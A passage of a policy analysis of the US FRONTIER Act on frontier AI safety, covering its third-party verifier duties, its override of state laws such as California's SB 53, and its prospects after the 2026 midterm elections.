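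Bullock also complained that under the June draft officials could punish a developer for failing to hire a reviewer, but perhaps not for ignoring the reviewer's advice. The July bill only partly fixes this. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to address each recommendation, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The listed penalties cover failing to respond, not failing to act, though the Under Secretary would have to address in rules when corrective action becomes mandatory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. If a model had inadequate safeguards but posed no imminent danger, much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules, which have not been written yet.

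### What would happen to the states' tiers

People opposed the June draft mainly because it would have overridden state laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, according to King, and Bullock thought the override made an otherwise good draft "net-negative as written". The narrower July version changed his mind, and King quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

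The July clause would bar states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. The word "new" could be read to exclude existing laws, but the sponsors say in their summary that the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If courts accepted the sponsors' reading, the federal tiers would replace the states'.

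Some companies would gain duties and others would lose them. The growing company in the example has only basic duties in California but would need a framework under the federal bill. A company that earned $700 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish and follow a framework in California, but would not have to under the federal bill.

The override also makes the rule against lowering thresholds matter more. California's legislature could respond to efficient but dangerous models by lowering SB 53's compute threshold, but if federal law displaced SB 53, that correction would probably have to come from Congress. A state could still argue that it may regulate models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A developer would reply that the clause refers to "an AI model"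 without mentioning size.

### After the midterm elections

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a package combining the separate bills. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)), but it does not seem to have had its hearing by 1 December.

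Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan now has less need of a Republican partner. Lau and colleagues relay a report by Politico that she was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would

- override only state laws that are less stringent;
- require developers to report more kinds of safety incident; and
- make developers disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits.

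The first change would let states keep stricter rules, but the tiers make it hard to tell which rules are stricter. SB 53 is stricter than the July bill for the company with $700 million in revenue but more lenient for the growing company. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole, provision by provision or company by company.

The last change would add a requirement tied to a capability that the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk leave out. That capability is close to the research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a threshold the company revised repeatedly in 2026 because it was so hard to measure. Congress could avoid some of that difficulty by requiring developers to report facts, such as how much of their research their models carry out, rather than whether the models have crossed a threshold.

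The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Trahan or another member would then have to reintroduce it. Even if they control both chambers, Democrats would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In June the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a San Francisco seat in November. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for developers that violate them and protection for whistleblowers.
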